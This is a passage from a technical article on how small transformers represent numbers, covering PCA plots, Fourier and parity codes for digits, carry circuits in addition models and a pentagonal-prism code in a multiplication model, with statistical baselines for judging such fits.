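The candidates should include features that have nothing to do with arithmetic. Karkada and colleagues examined how Gemma 2 2B, a language model, represents the US states, and found that the first component picked out states whose names take two tokens, such as New York. They left this component out of their maps because it reflected how the model splits up text, not geography. Multi-digit numbers can differ in the same way if some are single tokens and others are split.

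Step 2 adds the squared correlations so that the result doesn't depend on the arbitrary angle φ. A component with φ = 45° has a correlation of only 0.71 with both the cosine and the sine, but the squares add up to 1. Parity has no sine term, so its single squared correlation is enough.

These shares need a baseline, because a few waves can fit any short list of numbers well. For ten random numbers, the best of the five frequencies explains nearly half of the variance on average. Bai and colleagues fitted digit patterns in their multiplication model with six functions: a constant, the pairs at frequencies 1 and 2, and parity. The median R² was 0.84 for the embeddings, 0.95 for the output weights of the last MLP, and 0.99 for the final hidden state, after they had converted the weights and the hidden state into one value per digit. The same fit to ten random numbers would give an average R²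 of 5/9, or 0.56. The hidden state's R² is far above that, but the embeddings' is less impressive than it first looks. Adding frequencies 3 and 4 necessarily raised every R² to 1, because the full set of ten functions can reproduce any ten numbers exactly.

If a component orders the ten digits at random, the chance that all five even digits fall on one side of all five odd ones is 2 in 252, or 0.8%. A researcher who checks five components for this split has up to a 4% chance of finding one in noise. The shuffling in step 3 accounts for this.

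After removing PC1, Hindupur and colleagues tested whether the similarity of two numbers in their model depended only on the distance between them. For numbers below 800, distance explained about 81% of the variation in similarity, but almost none after any of 20 shuffles. Twenty shuffles can show only that a result is rarer than about 1 in 21. The gap here is so wide that more shuffles would hardly matter, but a closer result would need hundreds or thousands.

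Even a thorough search will miss a feature that isn't among the candidates it tests. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 113. The components of its embeddings look like noise when plotted against the numbers in their usual order. Nguyen then reordered the numbers by discrete logarithm, the exponent k for which 3ᵏ gives the number modulo 113, and several components became clear waves. The Gini coefficient of the frequency spectrum rose from 0.07 to 0.58, where 0 means all frequencies are equally strong and values near 1 mean a few dominate. One of the four strong frequencies corresponds to the parity of the logarithm, which a search for ordinary parity would miss.

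Nguyen's repeated runs also show what to expect from step 4. About 80% of the seeds produced the same mechanism, but the strong frequencies varied between seeds. This suggests that transformers tend to learn this task using a few Fourier pairs in the logarithm, though a particular frequency may be specific to one training run.

### When a number line looks like a circle

Numbers on an ordinary line can also produce curved plots and wave-like scores. Karkada and colleagues derived the components for evenly spaced points from x = −1 to x = 1 whose similarity decays exponentially with distance. The scores are again sines and cosines, but the frequencies aren't whole numbers of cycles, so the curve doesn't close. If similarity decays very slowly, PC1 follows sin(πx/2) and PC2 follows cos(πx). Since cos(πx) = 1 − 2 sin²(πx/2), the points lie on an arch-shaped parabola. Historical years form this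 kind of open curve in their word embeddings.

The ends of the arch bend towards each other when similarity decays faster. By the paper's formula, the end points have PC1 scores at 90% of the maximum if similarity falls by a factor of e over half the length of the line, and at 60% if it falls that much over 15% of the length. With only ten digits on the plot, a reader could easily mistake the gap between the ends for an irregularity in a circle.

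Several checks distinguish a circle from a line. On a circle, the first and last numbers should be as close together as any other neighbours, both in the plot and in the full activation space. The points should also be equally far from the centre of the plane, and the two components should have equal variance. On the line, PC1 has 2.3 times the variance of PC2 with the slower of those two decays but only about 1.4 times with the faster, so the variances become less useful as the decay gets faster.

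Neuroscientists have run into the same problem with recordings over time. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss work by Maxwell Shinn showing that PCA on smooth or slightly shifted signals produces oscillating components even when nothing in the data oscillates. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains how with a simple model. Each neuron produces the same bump of activity z(t), scaled by aᵢ and shifted by a small time τᵢ. To a good approximation,

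aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t)

so the data contain the bump and its derivative, which rises above zero and then falls below it. The derivative appears as a component that looks like one cycle of a wave. The same could happen in a transformer if each coordinate of the activations peaked smoothly around a slightly different number.

Slow waves over an ordered list of numbers are weak evidence of a periodic code, because a representation that varies smoothly along the list also favours slow waves. A frequency-1 pair over the ten digits might only be a bent number line. Parity or a frequency-2 pair is harder to explain this way if it ranks above the slower waves.

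### When the task itself asks for parity

A model can also separate even from odd numbers without any periodic code if its task treats the two groups differently. For example, the minimal transformer that Mahajne and Moldwin published in October 2026 has to output the most recent even number after each plus sign, so it must distinguish even numbers from odd ones. The separation is visible in its two-dimensional embeddings, which PCA would only rotate.

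The details of that plot don't fit a cycle. The even numbers are widely spaced and the odd ones tightly clustered, so 4 and 6 are much farther apart than 3 and 5, although both pairs differ by 2. In a circulant arrangement the two distances would be equal. Mahajne and Moldwin attribute the spacing to the task, since the model must tell 4 from 6 to output the right one, but after a plus sign it can ignore both 3 and 5. A cycle of the eleven tokens 0 to 10 would also have no parity component.

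The grouping seems to depend on which tokens matter to the rule, and little on arithmetic. If the rule had named 0, 1, 4, 7, 8 and 10 instead, the same training would presumably have spread out those six and bunched the rest. The split between even and odd became firm between training steps 5,000 and 10,000, and the error on the rule began to fall at around step 7,500. This timing is consistent with the rule driving the split, although Mahajne and Moldwin trained only one model from one seed.

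In the ten-digit code above, by contrast, the even digits and the odd digits form pentagons of the same size, and adding 2 moves every digit by the same angle. When parity appears in a component, a quick way to tell a periodic code from a grouping imposed by the task is therefore to compare the spread within the even group with the spread within the odd group. Clearly unequal spreads rule out an exactly cyclic code, but equal spreads don't prove that the code is periodic, because a task could require a model to distinguish the members of both groups equally well.

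## Following the carry through an addition model

Unlike parity, which depends on a single number, a carry depends on at least two digits and sometimes on digits further to the right, so a model has to combine information from several positions before it can add the carried 1. Kruthoff traced this process by running PCA after each attention block and each MLP, then removed parts of the models to see which sums went wrong.

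The main experiments use six copies of a two-layer transformer, each with different random starting weights. Each layer has two attention heads and an MLP with 128 hidden neurons. Any position can attend to any other, and the model outputs all three answer digits at once. Kruthoff trained the models on 30% of the possible sums.

### Five kinds of sum

Kruthoff sorts the sums into five classes by which columns reach 10. The hundreds column never does, because every total is below 1,000.

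| Class | Example | Column sums | Answer digits that need an extra one | Share of all sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 123 + 452 = 575 | 5, 7, 5 | none | 33.2% |
| Tens carry | 152 + 263 = 415 | 3, 11, 5 | hundreds | 22.3% |
| Units carry | 128 + 345 = 473 | 4, 6, 13 | tens | 22.3% |
| Both carry | 178 + 265 = 443 | 3, 13, 13 | hundreds and tens | 18.2% |
| Carry through a 9 | 148 + 257 = 405 | 3, 9, 15 | hundreds and tens | 4.0% |

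In the last class, the tens digits sum to 9, and the carry from the units raises this to 10, which carries a 1 into the hundreds. The hundreds digit therefore depends on all three columns.

Counting digit pairs shows that the hundreds and tens digits each need an extra one in 44.5% of sums. A yes-or-no feature varies most when its two groups are equal in size, and the two groups here are nearly equal, so a carry that moves the vectors at all has a good chance of becoming a leading component. The tens column adds up to exactly 9 in only 10.1% of sums. If this feature moved the vectors as far as a carry does, it would have 37% as much variance.

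### Layer 1: sorting the column sums

After attention and the skip connection combine a column's two digits, PC1 separates columns that add up to less than 10 from those that add up to 10 or more. At the units position, for example, the no-carry and tens-carry classes lie on one side and the other three classes lie on the other.

Attention can do only part of this sorting if its weights are the same for every pair of digits. The stream is then one vector that depends on the first digit, a, plus another that depends on the second, b, so the score along any direction has the form f(a) + g(b). Going from 4 + 5 to 5 + 5 changes this score by f(5) − f(4), the same amount as going from 4 + 0 to 5 + 0. Such a score can arrange the sums by size, but a jump at 10 requires a nonlinear step, such as the MLP.

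Kruthoff's plots fit this division of labour. After the first MLP, the groups are more compact, and at the tens and units positions PC2 separates the columns that sum to 9. Kruthoff points out that 9 is the only final digit that never comes with a carry. A column sum ending in 3 could be 3 or 13, but two digits can't add up to 19. In the tens column, a sum of 9 is also different because it passes on any carry from the units. Nothing carries into the units column, yet the 9s are separated there too, perhaps only because the MLP applies the same weights at every position.

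### Layer 2: finding where the extra one belongs

In the second layer, the three answer positions receive the column sums. In the run that Kruthoff describes in detail, one head supplies the sum of the column to the right, and the other head, together with the skip connection, supplies the column's own sum. Other runs typically had additional routes.

After this attention block, PC1 separates sums that need an extra one at that position from sums that don't, and PC2 roughly orders the answer digits. As the arithmetic requires, the tens-carry class falls in the carry group at the hundreds digit and in the no-carry group at the tens digit, while the units-carry class does the reverse. This makes the label more convincing, because a component that only identified the class would not regroup the classes by position. At the units digit, which never receives a carry, the plot resembles the one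 from layer 1.

Kruthoff then set parts of the trained models to zero. In every run, one of the two second-layer heads mattered more than the other, and Kruthoff calls it the decision head. The table gives average accuracy over the six runs for the two answer digits that can receive a carry:

| Answer digit | Class | Needs an extra one | Without the decision head | Without the final MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
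| Hundreds | No carry | no | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Hundreds | Tens carry | yes | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Hundreds | Units carry | no | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Hundreds | Both carry | yes | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Hundreds | Carry through a 9 | yes | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Tens | No carry | no | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Tens | Tens carry | no | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Tens | Units carry | yes | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Tens | Both carry | yes | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Tens | Carry through a 9 | yes | 1.00 | 0.00 |

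Without the decision head, the models still add the carried one wherever it belongs, but they also add it in many places where it doesn't. Subtracting one from the wrong answers corrects essentially all of them. In the plot, the classes no longer separate along PC1, and sums from different classes overlap. At the tens digit, for instance, the tens-carry class now mixes with the both-carry class, although only the both-carry class needs the carried one. Ablating the other head changes the details of the plot but leaves the classes separate.

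The averages are near 0.5, but results vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.38. Some models must therefore usually be right and others usually wrong. It is also unclear why the errors are always unneeded carries. The head's normal output may mainly suppress the extra carry, or the final MLP may add a carry when it receives a zero vector, which never happens in normal use.

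### The final MLP: adding the one

After the final MLP, the sums in the plot form rough groups by answer digit. Two sums whose answers have a 4 in the same place now lie close together, even if only one of them needed a carry.

The last column of the ablation table shows what this regrouping contributes. Without the final MLP, accuracy on the hundreds digit of tens-carry sums falls to 0.14, and in the other 0.86 of answers that digit is too low by exactly one. For 148 + 257, the model would typically answer 395, the result of adding each column separately and ignoring the carries. Accuracy stays at 0.89 or above wherever no carry comes in.

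Kruthoff also measured the regrouping directly. For sums with the same outcome, the range of similarities between their vectors shrank to 0.42 of its previous size at the hundreds digit, 0.13 at the tens and 0.28 at the units. Since the units digit never receives a carry, the MLP must also remove other differences, such as those between 2 + 1 and 3 + 0.

In one model, Kruthoff got an even cleaner result by ablating about 86 of the 128 hidden neurons, choosing those that were more active on a class of sums with carries than on sums without carries. The ablated model got every digit right except those that needed a carried one, which were all one too low.

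### A pentagon of digit pairs

PCA sometimes gave a different picture of the same stage. In one two-layer model, the first two components at the tens position after the second attention block form a pentagon. Each corner holds two digits that differ by 5, in the order {0,5}, {1,6}, {2,7}, {3,8}, {4,9} around the pentagon. These components are the Fourier pair at frequency 2. They rank above any lower-frequency wave, so the pentagon is unlikely to be a bent number line.

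Sums that need an extra one form a second pentagon, turned by one corner relative to the first. The turn makes sense if the plane still encodes the column sum before the carry. Let r be the last digit of the column sum and c the incoming carry, so that the answer digit is d = (r + c) mod 10. A frequency-2 circle places the sum at an angle of

72° × r = 72° × (d − c)

For a given answer digit, a carry of 1 therefore turns the point back by one corner (72°). A 7 that came from 6 plus the carry lies at the corner {1,6}, while a 7 without a carry lies at {2,7}.

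The plane alone can't distinguish 2 from 7 or show whether a carry is due. PC3 separates sums that need the extra 1 from those that don't, and digits below 5 from digits of 5 or more. Going once around the pentagon leads from 0 to 5, with a jump along PC3.

In the multiplication model of Bai and colleagues, parity distinguishes the two digits at each corner, n and n + 5. A split at 5, which separates 0–4 from 5–9, would also distinguish them. If the split takes the values +1 and −1, 84% of its variance over the ten digits is at frequency 1, 12% is at frequency 3 and 4% is in the parity vector. Its correlation with parity is 0.2, so a search for parity would probably miss it.

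Kruthoff ablated heads, MLPs and groups of neurons, but not single directions. The results show which parts the model needs in order to carry correctly, but don't establish whether it reads its digits from the pentagon.

### What changed in other runs

The other five copies of the main model showed the same progression from column sums to carries. In some runs, including the pentagon model, the carry was in a later component.

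One-layer models never grouped the sums by whether a digit needed a carried 1. In the plots after attention, columns were grouped by whether their digits added up to at least 10, and the digits were roughly in order within each group, but the groups overlapped a good deal. Kruthoff concludes that these models don't implement the carrying algorithm.

Other work suggests that one layer can handle some carries. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) studied a one-layer, three-head model of five-digit addition. For a middle digit of the answer, they found that one head adds the two digits in that column, another checks whether the next column to the right carries or adds up to 9, and the third checks for a carry one column further right. Replacing the adding head's output with its average raised the loss on questions without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing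 the same to either other head raised it only to 0.08. They propose, but did not test, that the MLP looks up the answer from the 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 possible combinations. Such an MLP would combine the carry with the digit in a single step, so there might be no separate carry stage for PCA to find.

The two-layer models also varied in how they handled the carry. In one run that Kruthoff trained on only 10% of the sums, the first layer's attention had already brought in the neighbouring column's sum, so the second attention block did not separate the sums by carry. The final MLP still added the one. In models with 1,024 hidden neurons, the PCA plots looked much the same, but in most runs removing the whole final MLP reduced accuracy on every kind of sum, so Kruthoff had to select about 650 neurons to isolate the carrying.

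Three-layer models gave similar plots, but ablating any one head in the last two layers had little effect. In some runs, the unneeded carries reappeared only after Kruthoff removed the entire second attention block and one head of the third.

Matching PCA plots can come from models in which the same block serves a different function in each. The clearest example is a model trained on three-digit sums plus 100 six-digit sums, which reached 93% accuracy on the six-digit ones. Its plots showed the usual sequence, with column sums in layer 1 and carries in layer 2. But when Kruthoff ablated the final MLP, the model still handled carries into the first three answer digits, while its accuracy on the other sums dropped.

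### Three clusters in other addition and subtraction models

*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024; earlier titled *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*) provides an independent comparison using a larger set of models. Its 46 models were trained on numbers of 5 to 15 digits, and 29 of them made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. The models write the answer from left to right, so the first digit may depend on a carry that starts in the units and passes through a run of 9s.

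Quirke and colleagues give each column one of three values: 0 if its digits add up to 8 or less, 1 if they add up to 10 or more, and U, for uncertain, if they add up to 9. The units column never has the value U, since nothing carries into it. To combine two columns, the algorithm keeps the left column's value unless it is U, and otherwise takes the right column's value. In 555 + 448, the columns from left to right have the values U, U and 1. Combining the first two gives U, and combining that with the last gives 1, so the answer, 1003, starts with a 1.

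Their PCA shows this three-way split in the outputs of single heads. The published plots cover three heads in a five-digit addition model, and in each plot the questions form separate clusters for 0, 1 and U. Kruthoff found the same groups after the first MLP. A head's output can reflect both digits in this model because the head attends to them together from a later position, whereas in Kruthoff's first layer one of the two digits arrives through the skip connection.

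The clusters are weaker evidence than they appear. Quirke and colleagues used clustering as one criterion for selecting heads that do this job, so finding clusters in those heads is partly a result of the selection. For two heads in one model, they report that the plot could show either two states or three. The plots also cover only one column at a time, so they can't establish that the model resolves a chain of 9s.

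Patching experiments in four models provided better evidence for that step. Swapping in activations that differed only in the deciding carry changed only the answer digit affected by that carry, and control swaps did not. Several heads delivered the same carry, so no single head was necessary. Kruthoff's two-layer models, by contrast, relied heavily on one decision head.

Subtraction works in a similar way in the models that do both operations. A column must borrow if its upper digit is smaller than its lower one, and the uncertain case is when the two digits are equal. Many heads handle both carries and borrows, but along different directions. In one model, the borrow directions for positive and negative answers had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with each other, but only about 0.21 with the carry direction for addition.

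*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes another small addition model with a similar division between layers. When the model is trained with a penalty that favours sparse attention, its first layer attends to the two digits of a column, and its second attends to the carry only when the sum has one.

### Carries in larger models and in multiplication

Kruthoff also looked for the carry in Llemma 7B, a language model trained for mathematics. From about layer 15 on, PCA showed the same two groupings, by whether a column reaches 10 and by whether a digit needs an extra 1. Unlike the small models, Llemma spread the work over many layers.

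In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a related arrangement in Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer language model, as it added three ten-digit numbers. At the last layer, the vectors form ten clusters by answer digit, and each cluster divides into three by the incoming carry, which can be 0, 1 or 2. Most wrong answers are off by one, and their vectors tend to lie in the gaps between clusters. Wen and colleagues mapped the vectors with UMAP, a nonlinear method that mainly preserves which points are close together, so the maps can't show how much variance the carry explains.

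A multiplication model passes through the stages in the same order as Kruthoff's models. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers written with a space between adjacent digits. In their data, the carry into a column can be as large as 30. At the space before each answer digit, the vectors form a ring in the leading principal components. In a nonlinear map of the vectors at one of these spaces, the points are ordered by carry after the fourth layer, but grouped by answer digit after the last layer.

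To test whether the model uses this state, Satariyan and colleagues paired problems that had the same or nearly the same column sum but different carries (5 and 10), then copied the vector at that position from the first problem to the second. The answer digit changed to the one implied by the copied carry in 46% of cases after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Because the column sums in each pair are the same or nearly so, this test can't distinguish a vector that holds the carry from one that holds the column's total with the carry already added.

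## Parity and nested digit clusters in a multiplication model

In long multiplication, each column adds up several products of digits before the carry comes in. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and let aᵢ and bⱼ be digits of the two factors. The total of column k, including the carry rₖ₋₁ from the column to its right, is

tₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ + rₖ₋₁ (over all pairs with i + j = k)

The answer digit cₖ is tₖ modulo 10, and the outgoing carry rₖ is tₖ/10 rounded down. For 8331 × 5015, the products in column 3 sum to 1 × 5 + 3 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 8 × 5 = 48. Adding the carry of 1 from column 2 gives t₃ = 49, so the answer digit is 9 and the carry to the next column is 4. Since carries pass from right to left, c₃ can depend on ten of the sixteen digit products.

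In October 2025, Bai and colleagues reverse-engineered a two-layer, four-head transformer that had learned to multiply four-digit numbers. PCA of its attention outputs shows clusters of digits inside larger clusters. PCA of its final hidden state shows the pentagonal prism mentioned earlier.

### Training with steps that disappear

The model was trained with a method from *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024). CoT stands for chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. At first, each training example includes all of these steps. For 8331 × 5015, these are the partial products 41,655, 83,310, 0 and 41,655,000, with running totals in between. Training then deletes the steps a few tokens at a time, starting from the left, until only the question and the answer remain. All numbers appear with their last digit first, so the model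 produces c₀ before c₁.

Bai and colleagues used 80,800 training examples and deleted eight tokens of working per epoch (one pass through the data). After 13 epochs the model got all 1,000 test problems right. An identical model that never saw the working reached about 1% accuracy, and training it for 60 epochs didn't help. It got about 81% of the individual digits right in the eight-digit answers. It learned the digits c₀, c₁ and c₇ first and got stuck on the middle ones. A 12-layer model with eight heads per layer did no better.

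The size of this gap depends on the set-up. Deng and colleagues started from GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model already trained on text, and used ten times as many examples. Their model reached 29% accuracy on four-digit multiplication without written steps. Bai and colleagues also raised their two-layer model's accuracy to 99% without written steps. They did this by adding a second training objective, which was to predict tₖ from the outputs of second-layer heads by linear regression.

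### Clusters within clusters

Suppose that a first-layer head, at one answer position, puts a share α of its attention on a digit a and the remaining 1 − α on a digit b. Let u(n) be the vector that digit n contributes after the head's value and output matrices. The head output is then

α u(a) + (1 − α) u(b)

plus a constant. Ten values of a and ten of b give 100 possible outputs. Mathematicians call this set a Minkowski sum, which means that every point of one set has been added to every point of another. If α is well above one half, a decides which part of the plot an output falls in, and b moves it a shorter distance within that part. Bai and colleagues found this nested arrangement in their PCA plots of head outputs.

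The covariance of the head output follows from the usual rule for a weighted sum. Writing Σₐ and Σ_b for the covariances of the two digits' vectors, and C for the covariance between them,

Cov = α²Σₐ + (1 − α)²Σ_b + α(1 − α)(C + Cᵀ)

If the two digits are independent, C is zero and the last term disappears. With α = 0.8, the weights on the two remaining terms are 0.64 and 0.04. If Σₐ and Σ_b are equal, the ratio of the variances due to the two digits is 16 to 1, so a accounts for 94% of the total. Distances scale with the unsquared weights, 0.8 and 0.2, so the spacing between the large clusters is four times the spacing inside them.

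The derivation holds only if α is the same for every pair of digits. If the head attended more strongly to some digits than to others, the contribution of b would depend on a, and the clusters would differ in size. The formula also omits token position, which would add variance if α varied across inputs or if the analysis pooled several answer positions.

Equal covariances are a reasonable assumption in the first layer, because both digits pass through the same embedding and head matrices. The leading digits are an exception. Deng and colleagues used only full-length numbers, in which the first digit is never 0. If the later study did the same, its leading digits ran from 1 to 9, which would reduce the variance of digit size by 19% but the variance of parity by only about 1%.

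When the covariances are equal, the formula simplifies to 0.68Σ. The head output then has the same principal components as the digit vectors, and each small cluster is a quarter-size copy of the whole arrangement. Every component depends on both a and b. If PC1 of the digit vectors is parity, PC1 of the head output is 0.8 times the parity of a plus 0.2 times the parity of b. It equals +1 when both digits are even, +0.6 when only a is even, −0.6 when only b is even, and −1 when both are odd. Colouring the plot by the parity of a would show two clean groups, so a reader could easily miss that the position along this axis also depends on the parity of b.

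Unequal attention doesn't guarantee separate clusters. If u placed the ten digits one unit apart on a straight line, then with α = 0.8 the pairs (3, 4) and (4, 0) would both land at 3.2. On such a line, the clusters stay separate only if α exceeds 0.9. Clusters can separate more easily when the digit vectors spread out in several dimensions, so clean nesting is evidence about both how the head represents digits and where it attends.

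### From a sum to a product

Bai and colleagues describe the heads as implementing partial products by forming Minkowski sums. A sum of two digit vectors identifies both digits, but it doesn't yet multiply them. Changing b from 3 to 4 moves the head output by the same vector whatever a is, but it raises the product by 2 if a is 2 and by 7 if a is 7. No linear readout of the head output can therefore give the product exactly.

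Parity shows what is missing. Writing p(n) for (−1)ⁿ as before,

p(ab) = ½[1 + p(a) + p(b) − p(a)p(b)]

The head can supply p(a) and p(b), but the last term requires multiplying them. With fixed attention, this multiplication has to happen in a later non-linear step, most naturally the first-layer MLP. Squaring a sum is one way to get a product. For example, the square of 0.8a + 0.2b contains the term 0.32ab. Hidden neurons with curved or kinked responses can approximate a square.

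A linear probe can appear to find the product of two digits in activations that encode only the digits themselves. Over all pairs of digits from 0 to 9, the best additive approximation to ab is 4.5a + 4.5b − 20.25, which explains 83% of the variance. The figure is the same for the sum of the products in a column if all the digits are random. A probe for the column total is therefore evidence of multiplication only if its R² is clearly above 0.83.

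The attention patterns show how the two layers could divide the rest of the work. At successive answer positions, first-layer heads attend to pairs of digits. Second-layer heads then attend to those earlier positions and collect the pair results needed for the current column. Bai and colleagues call this caching and retrieving, and draw it as a tree with digits as its leaves. The model trained to predict column totals also solves the task and has a similar tree, but one of its second-layer heads also attends to all the necessary digits at once.

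### The pentagonal prism

In the final hidden state, the digits are the ones that the model is about to write. PC1 is the parity vector, and PC2 and PC3 are the Fourier pair at frequency 2. This pair places digit n at an angle of 72° × n. The result is two parallel pentagons, one for even digits and one for odd, which form the ends of a prism:

| Angle in the PC2–PC3 plane | Even pentagon | Odd pentagon |
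|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 5 |
| 72° | 6 | 1 |
| 144° | 2 | 7 |
| 216° | 8 | 3 |
| 288° | 4 | 9 |

Each row is one of the prism's long edges. Adding 5 to a digit moves it along that edge to the other pentagon, adding 2 turns it by 144° within its pentagon, and adding 1 turns it by 72° and switches pentagons. In Kruthoff's addition model, digits that differ by 5 shared a corner.

The order of the components constrains the prism's proportions. Let a digit's parity coordinate be ±h and let each pentagon have radius r. If all digits are equally common, parity can be PC1 only if h is greater than 0.71r, by the same reasoning as for the ten-digit code above. The distance between the pentagons, 2h, is then more than 1.41r, while neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 1.18r apart. The closest digits to 7 are therefore 1 and 3, and 6 and 8 are farther away. The ranking of the components could change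 with the answer digit, since three quarters of products of random whole numbers are even. At c₀ this would cut the variance of parity by a quarter.

Three dimensions are enough to identify the correct digit. Suppose the unembedding vector for each digit lies at that digit's corner of the same prism. A digit's logit is the dot product of its unembedding vector and the hidden state. With h = r = 1 and the hidden state at 7's corner, the digit 7 gets a logit of 2, the digits 1 and 3 get 1.31, and the remaining digits get 0.19 or less.

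Parity and the remainder modulo 5 are also a natural pair of features for the last digit of a product. Multiplying by 5 gives a last digit of 0 if the other factor is even and 5 if it is odd. When the multiplier is 2, the last digit depends only on the other factor's remainder modulo 5. Both multiplications lose information about the other factor, whereas addition can always be undone by subtracting. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, studied this loss in one-layer transformers that multiply modulo composite numbers such as 165 = 3 × 5 × 11. They sorted the numbers by their greatest common divisor with the modulus, which for modulus 10 would give {1, 3, 7, 9}, {2, 4, 6, 8}, {5} and {0}. The embeddings were organised around such classes, and within each of the larger classes a subset of the available frequencies held over 94% of the spectral energy. The prism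 doesn't set 0 or 5 apart in this way, but it represents the answer after the columns have been added, when the original factors no longer matter.

A binary multiplier shows how useful parity can be for carries. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes the view that multiplication is hard because distant digits interact, and blames the usual combination of a one-dimensional sequence and a fixed number of layers. Wei arranged the products of binary digits in a grid and trained a small network to update each cell from its immediate neighbours, over and over. The network receives both the value v of a cell and its parity, cos(πv). In binary, the digit to keep is

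v mod 2 = ½ − ½ cos(πv)

and the carry is half of what remains, v/2 − ¼ + ¼ cos(πv). Both are linear in the two inputs. With 321 parameters and training on numbers of two to six bits, the network got every tested product right up to 4,096 bits. Transformers given the same grid and the same inputs learned the single update perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. Parity was part of the input by design, so the experiment shows why a network might want it, and leaves open whether a decimal transformer uses it for carries. In decimal, parity alone wouldn't be enough, since the digit to keep also depends on the remainder modulo 5.

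### Testing the Fourier fits

The evidence for a periodic code is the plot and the six-function fits described earlier. The fits use periods of 10, 5 and 2, which Bai and colleagues took from *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025).

The baseline of 0.56 for random numbers comes from a general result. Soch (2025), in *Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination*, proves that fitting p functions, one of them constant, to n random values gives an average R² of (p − 1)/(n − 1). Some simple patterns that nobody would call periodic do better:

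| Values over the ten digits | R² with the six functions |
|---|---|
| Random numbers (average) | 0.56 |
| 1 for one digit, 0 for all others | 0.56 |
| The digit itself, 0 to 9 | 0.84 |
| −1 for 0–4, +1 for 5–9 | 0.88 |
| Embeddings (median) | 0.84 |
| Output weights of the last MLP (median) | 0.95 |
| Final hidden state (median) | 0.99 |

The embeddings score no higher than a plain number line would, so the fit gives no reason to prefer a circle, though it doesn't show that they form a line either. About one random vector in ten would reach 0.84. A median that high over many coordinates is less likely to arise by chance than a single value, but the difference is smaller than it would be if the coordinates were independent, because after centring they are all combinations of at most nine patterns over the digits.

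The other two scores are higher than those of any simple pattern in the table. Only about 1% of random vectors would reach 0.95, and about 0.04% would reach 0.99. But random vectors are too lenient a comparison, because Bai and colleagues got one value per digit by multiplying the MLP weights and the hidden states by the embedding matrix, which favours patterns the embeddings already contain. A random hidden state multiplied the same way would probably score around 0.84, like the embeddings themselves. Compared with 0.84, 0.99 is still a clear improvement and 0.95 is a more modest one.

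Getting the answer right also wouldn't be enough to explain the hidden state's R² of 0.99. If the model shares one matrix between its embedding and unembedding, as GPT-2 does, the ten values are essentially the logits of the ten digits. Logits that were high for the correct digit and equal for all the others would give an R² of 0.56 (second row of the table). A value of 0.99 means the wrong digits' logits also have a definite order.

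Adding frequencies 3 and 4 would make any set of numbers fit perfectly, so a stricter test of the prism would instead fit only the constant, parity and the frequency-2 pair. Random numbers would then average 3/9, or 0.33, and a number line would reach only 0.21.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) proves that concentration on a few frequencies is necessary but not sufficient for a linear classifier to sort numbers by their remainder. It finds spikes at the right periods in many language models and word embeddings, but the sorting works in only some of them. A spike at period 2 shows that parity affects the vectors on average, but other differences between numbers may be large enough to mix the even and odd ones together. The PCA plot of the final hidden state is better evidence on this point than the regressions, because the even and odd digits visibly separate in it.

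### The failed model and the missing intervention

The corresponding plot for the model trained without working shows no prism. Bai and colleagues treat the Fourier code as one of the efficient representations that this model lacks. This comparison is weakened because the failed model gets most of the middle digits wrong. If a plot colours hidden states by the correct digit when the model predicts a different one, the colours will be mixed even if the model has a regular code for its own answers. It would be fairer to colour the states by the predicted digit, or to compare the two models at c₀, which both learn. A prism at c₀ in the failed model would mean that the code comes with predicting digits correctly and has little to do with solving the harder columns.

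Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments with larger language models included the sort of controls that would help here. They described each number from 0 to 99 by a straight line plus circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, a shape that they call a helix, and patched the fitted vectors into the model in place of the real ones. They compared the result with patches built from polynomials and from the same number of principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. For GPT-J, the share of the full patch's effect that each substitute recovered was:

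| Task | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 74% | 37% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 85% | 62% |

For addition, the periodic functions clearly capture something that the model uses and that a smooth curve misses. On the one multiplication task, they barely beat the polynomial, and the principal components beat both. GPT-J is a much larger model doing a different kind of multiplication, so this result isn't direct evidence against the prism. But it is a reason not to assume that a Fourier code matters as much for multiplication as it does for addition.

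Bai and colleagues did not ablate their model's parity component. Given the prism geometry, reversing the sign of a hidden state's PC1 score, measured from the midpoint between the two pentagons, should move the state along a long edge of the prism, so a model about to write 7 should write 2 instead.

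## Circles of logarithms in a model of modular arithmetic

In the multiplication model of Bai and colleagues, PC1 separated even digits from odd ones. In *Learning to grok*, Tianyu He, Darshil Doshi, Aritra Das and Andrey Gromov also found a split between even and odd, as well as circles, in transformers they trained on modular arithmetic. They could see these patterns only after labelling each number by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed number must be raised to give that number.

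### Inferring a rule from examples

Each task is a rule z = ax + by modulo 29, with its own fixed a and b. There are 29 × 29 = 841 such rules. The model never sees a or b. Its prompt consists of up to 32 triples (x, y, z) that follow the same rule, and it learns to predict z in each triple. The team trained models on some of the rules and tested them on others. Models needed at least two layers to handle new rules. They also needed training batches that represented every rule equally, because they learned nothing from randomly drawn ones.

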